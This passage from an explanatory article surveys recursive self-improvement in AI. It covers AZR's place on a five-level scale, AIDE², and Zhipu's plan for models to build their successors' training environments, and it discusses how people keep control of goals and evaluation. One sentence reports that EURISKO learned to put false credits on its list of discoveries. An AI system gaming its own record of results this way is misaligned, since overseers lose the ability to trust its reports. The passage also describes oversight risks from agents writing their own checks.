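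A stricter definition requires the method of improvement to change too. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) separates updates to what a system can do from updates to the procedure that improves it. AZR makes only the first kind. The model can't change its reward formula, add a fourth type of problem or extend its training beyond 500 steps. The paper's highest level also requires each update to bring a larger gain than the one before, whereas self-play runs like AZR's have mostly made their largest gains early. The paper's levels are for robots, but the distinction between the two kinds of update applies just as well to software.

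Other systems come closer to changing the procedure. 虎嗅网 describes one called AIDE², which ran without supervision for eight days and found seven improvements to its own harness (the tools and instructions around a model). In another experiment, Self-Rewriting, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters directly. Over eight rounds, it gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models either didn't improve or made themselves worse.

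Such systems spend most of their effort checking whether a change helped. In one study that the survey covers, verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the total cost. AZR has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since up to four fifths of its responses are used only to measure how hard its problems are.

AIDE²'s improvements also worked on tasks it had not seen. But according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an earlier explainer on the same site, nobody has shown that the improved version is better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion would require that. The explainer adds that people still set the goals and control the evaluation in all such systems, with good reason. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own rules, learned to put false credits on its list of discoveries. AZR's proposer can choose its exercises but can't rewrite the interpreter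 that marks them.

### Where AZR falls on a five-level scale

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from Tsinghua, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They sort self-improving AI into five levels by how much of the process the AI controls. The level descriptions in the table come from The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), and the last column applies them to AZR.

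| Level | What the AI does | Does AZR do this? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Yes |
| 2 | Diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them | Partly: the solver's success rate guides the difficulty, but the remedy is always more puzzles |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next | Yes, within three types of Python problem |
| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after release | No |
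| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | No |

AZR is probably best described as a narrow case of level 3, because it does decide what to learn next but has very few options. The scale measures control and indicates little about breadth or results, so a weak system could still reach a high level. For example, AZR's 3-billion-parameter model is at the same level as its 14-billion-parameter one.

The researchers classified 491 existing papers, putting 75.4% at levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at level 5. A level 5 classification doesn't mean that a system is on its way to superintelligence. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes two versions of level 5, "structural" and "effective", apparently from the same scheme. A system reaches the structural version if it changes its own method of improvement and keeps using the change. The effective version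 requires evidence from independent testing, on a comparable budget, that the system's successors are better. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains from one generation of models to the next are still an open problem.

Even at level 5 of the scheme, people can still set objectives, protect the tests and veto releases. Large AI companies use different measures in their safety policies. OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI research is full automation, and one sign of reaching it would be that a generation of model improvement consistently takes a fifth of the time that similar work took in 2024. AZR is far from this threshold because it automates the writing of exercises and leaves the research to people.

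#### Zhipu's plan to produce its own data

Zhipu has announced plans to go much further than AZR by training its next generation of GLM models in environments that the previous generation built, according to *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Models would generate training data by playing against one another. Rules, code execution, other models and human spot checks would then filter the data. Zhipu wants to use the results in pretraining as well as later training, which would address the shortage of text that AZR leaves untouched. Agents would also write their own checking programs and test whether tasks have a solution. People wrote the checks in AZR, so having agents write them adds a new source of error.

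The company's first result is in engineering, not training. In two weeks, agents running on its GLM-5.3 model made the software that serves a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, about three times as fast. 吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, reports that the agents did most of the work and that Tang sees each finished task as a training ground for later models. Because these tasks come from a real need, they are less likely to be pointless than puzzles a model invents for their own sake.

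Tang calls this the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement and says the full version is still far off. People still set the goals, build the feedback and review every risky change. The agents got stuck more often on working out why something had gone wrong than on writing code, which seldom stopped them. A message that speed fell by 20% doesn't show which part of the system is at fault, so Zhipu's engineers built quick, separate checks for correctness, where the time goes and which option is faster. In one such case, the agents cut a data transfer from more than 30% of the time to under 1%. AZR needs only a single right-or-wrong result because its programs are just a few lines long. Larger tasks apparently need much more detailed feedback, and people have to design it.

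In November, Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical route to artificial general intelligence, but warned that AI able to improve its own development would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). The same month, jacquesthibs (2026) wrote in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That goal is hard to reconcile with the human review Tang described in September, unless "fully" excludes the goals and the checks, in the way that the "zero" in Absolute Zero excludes pretraining.
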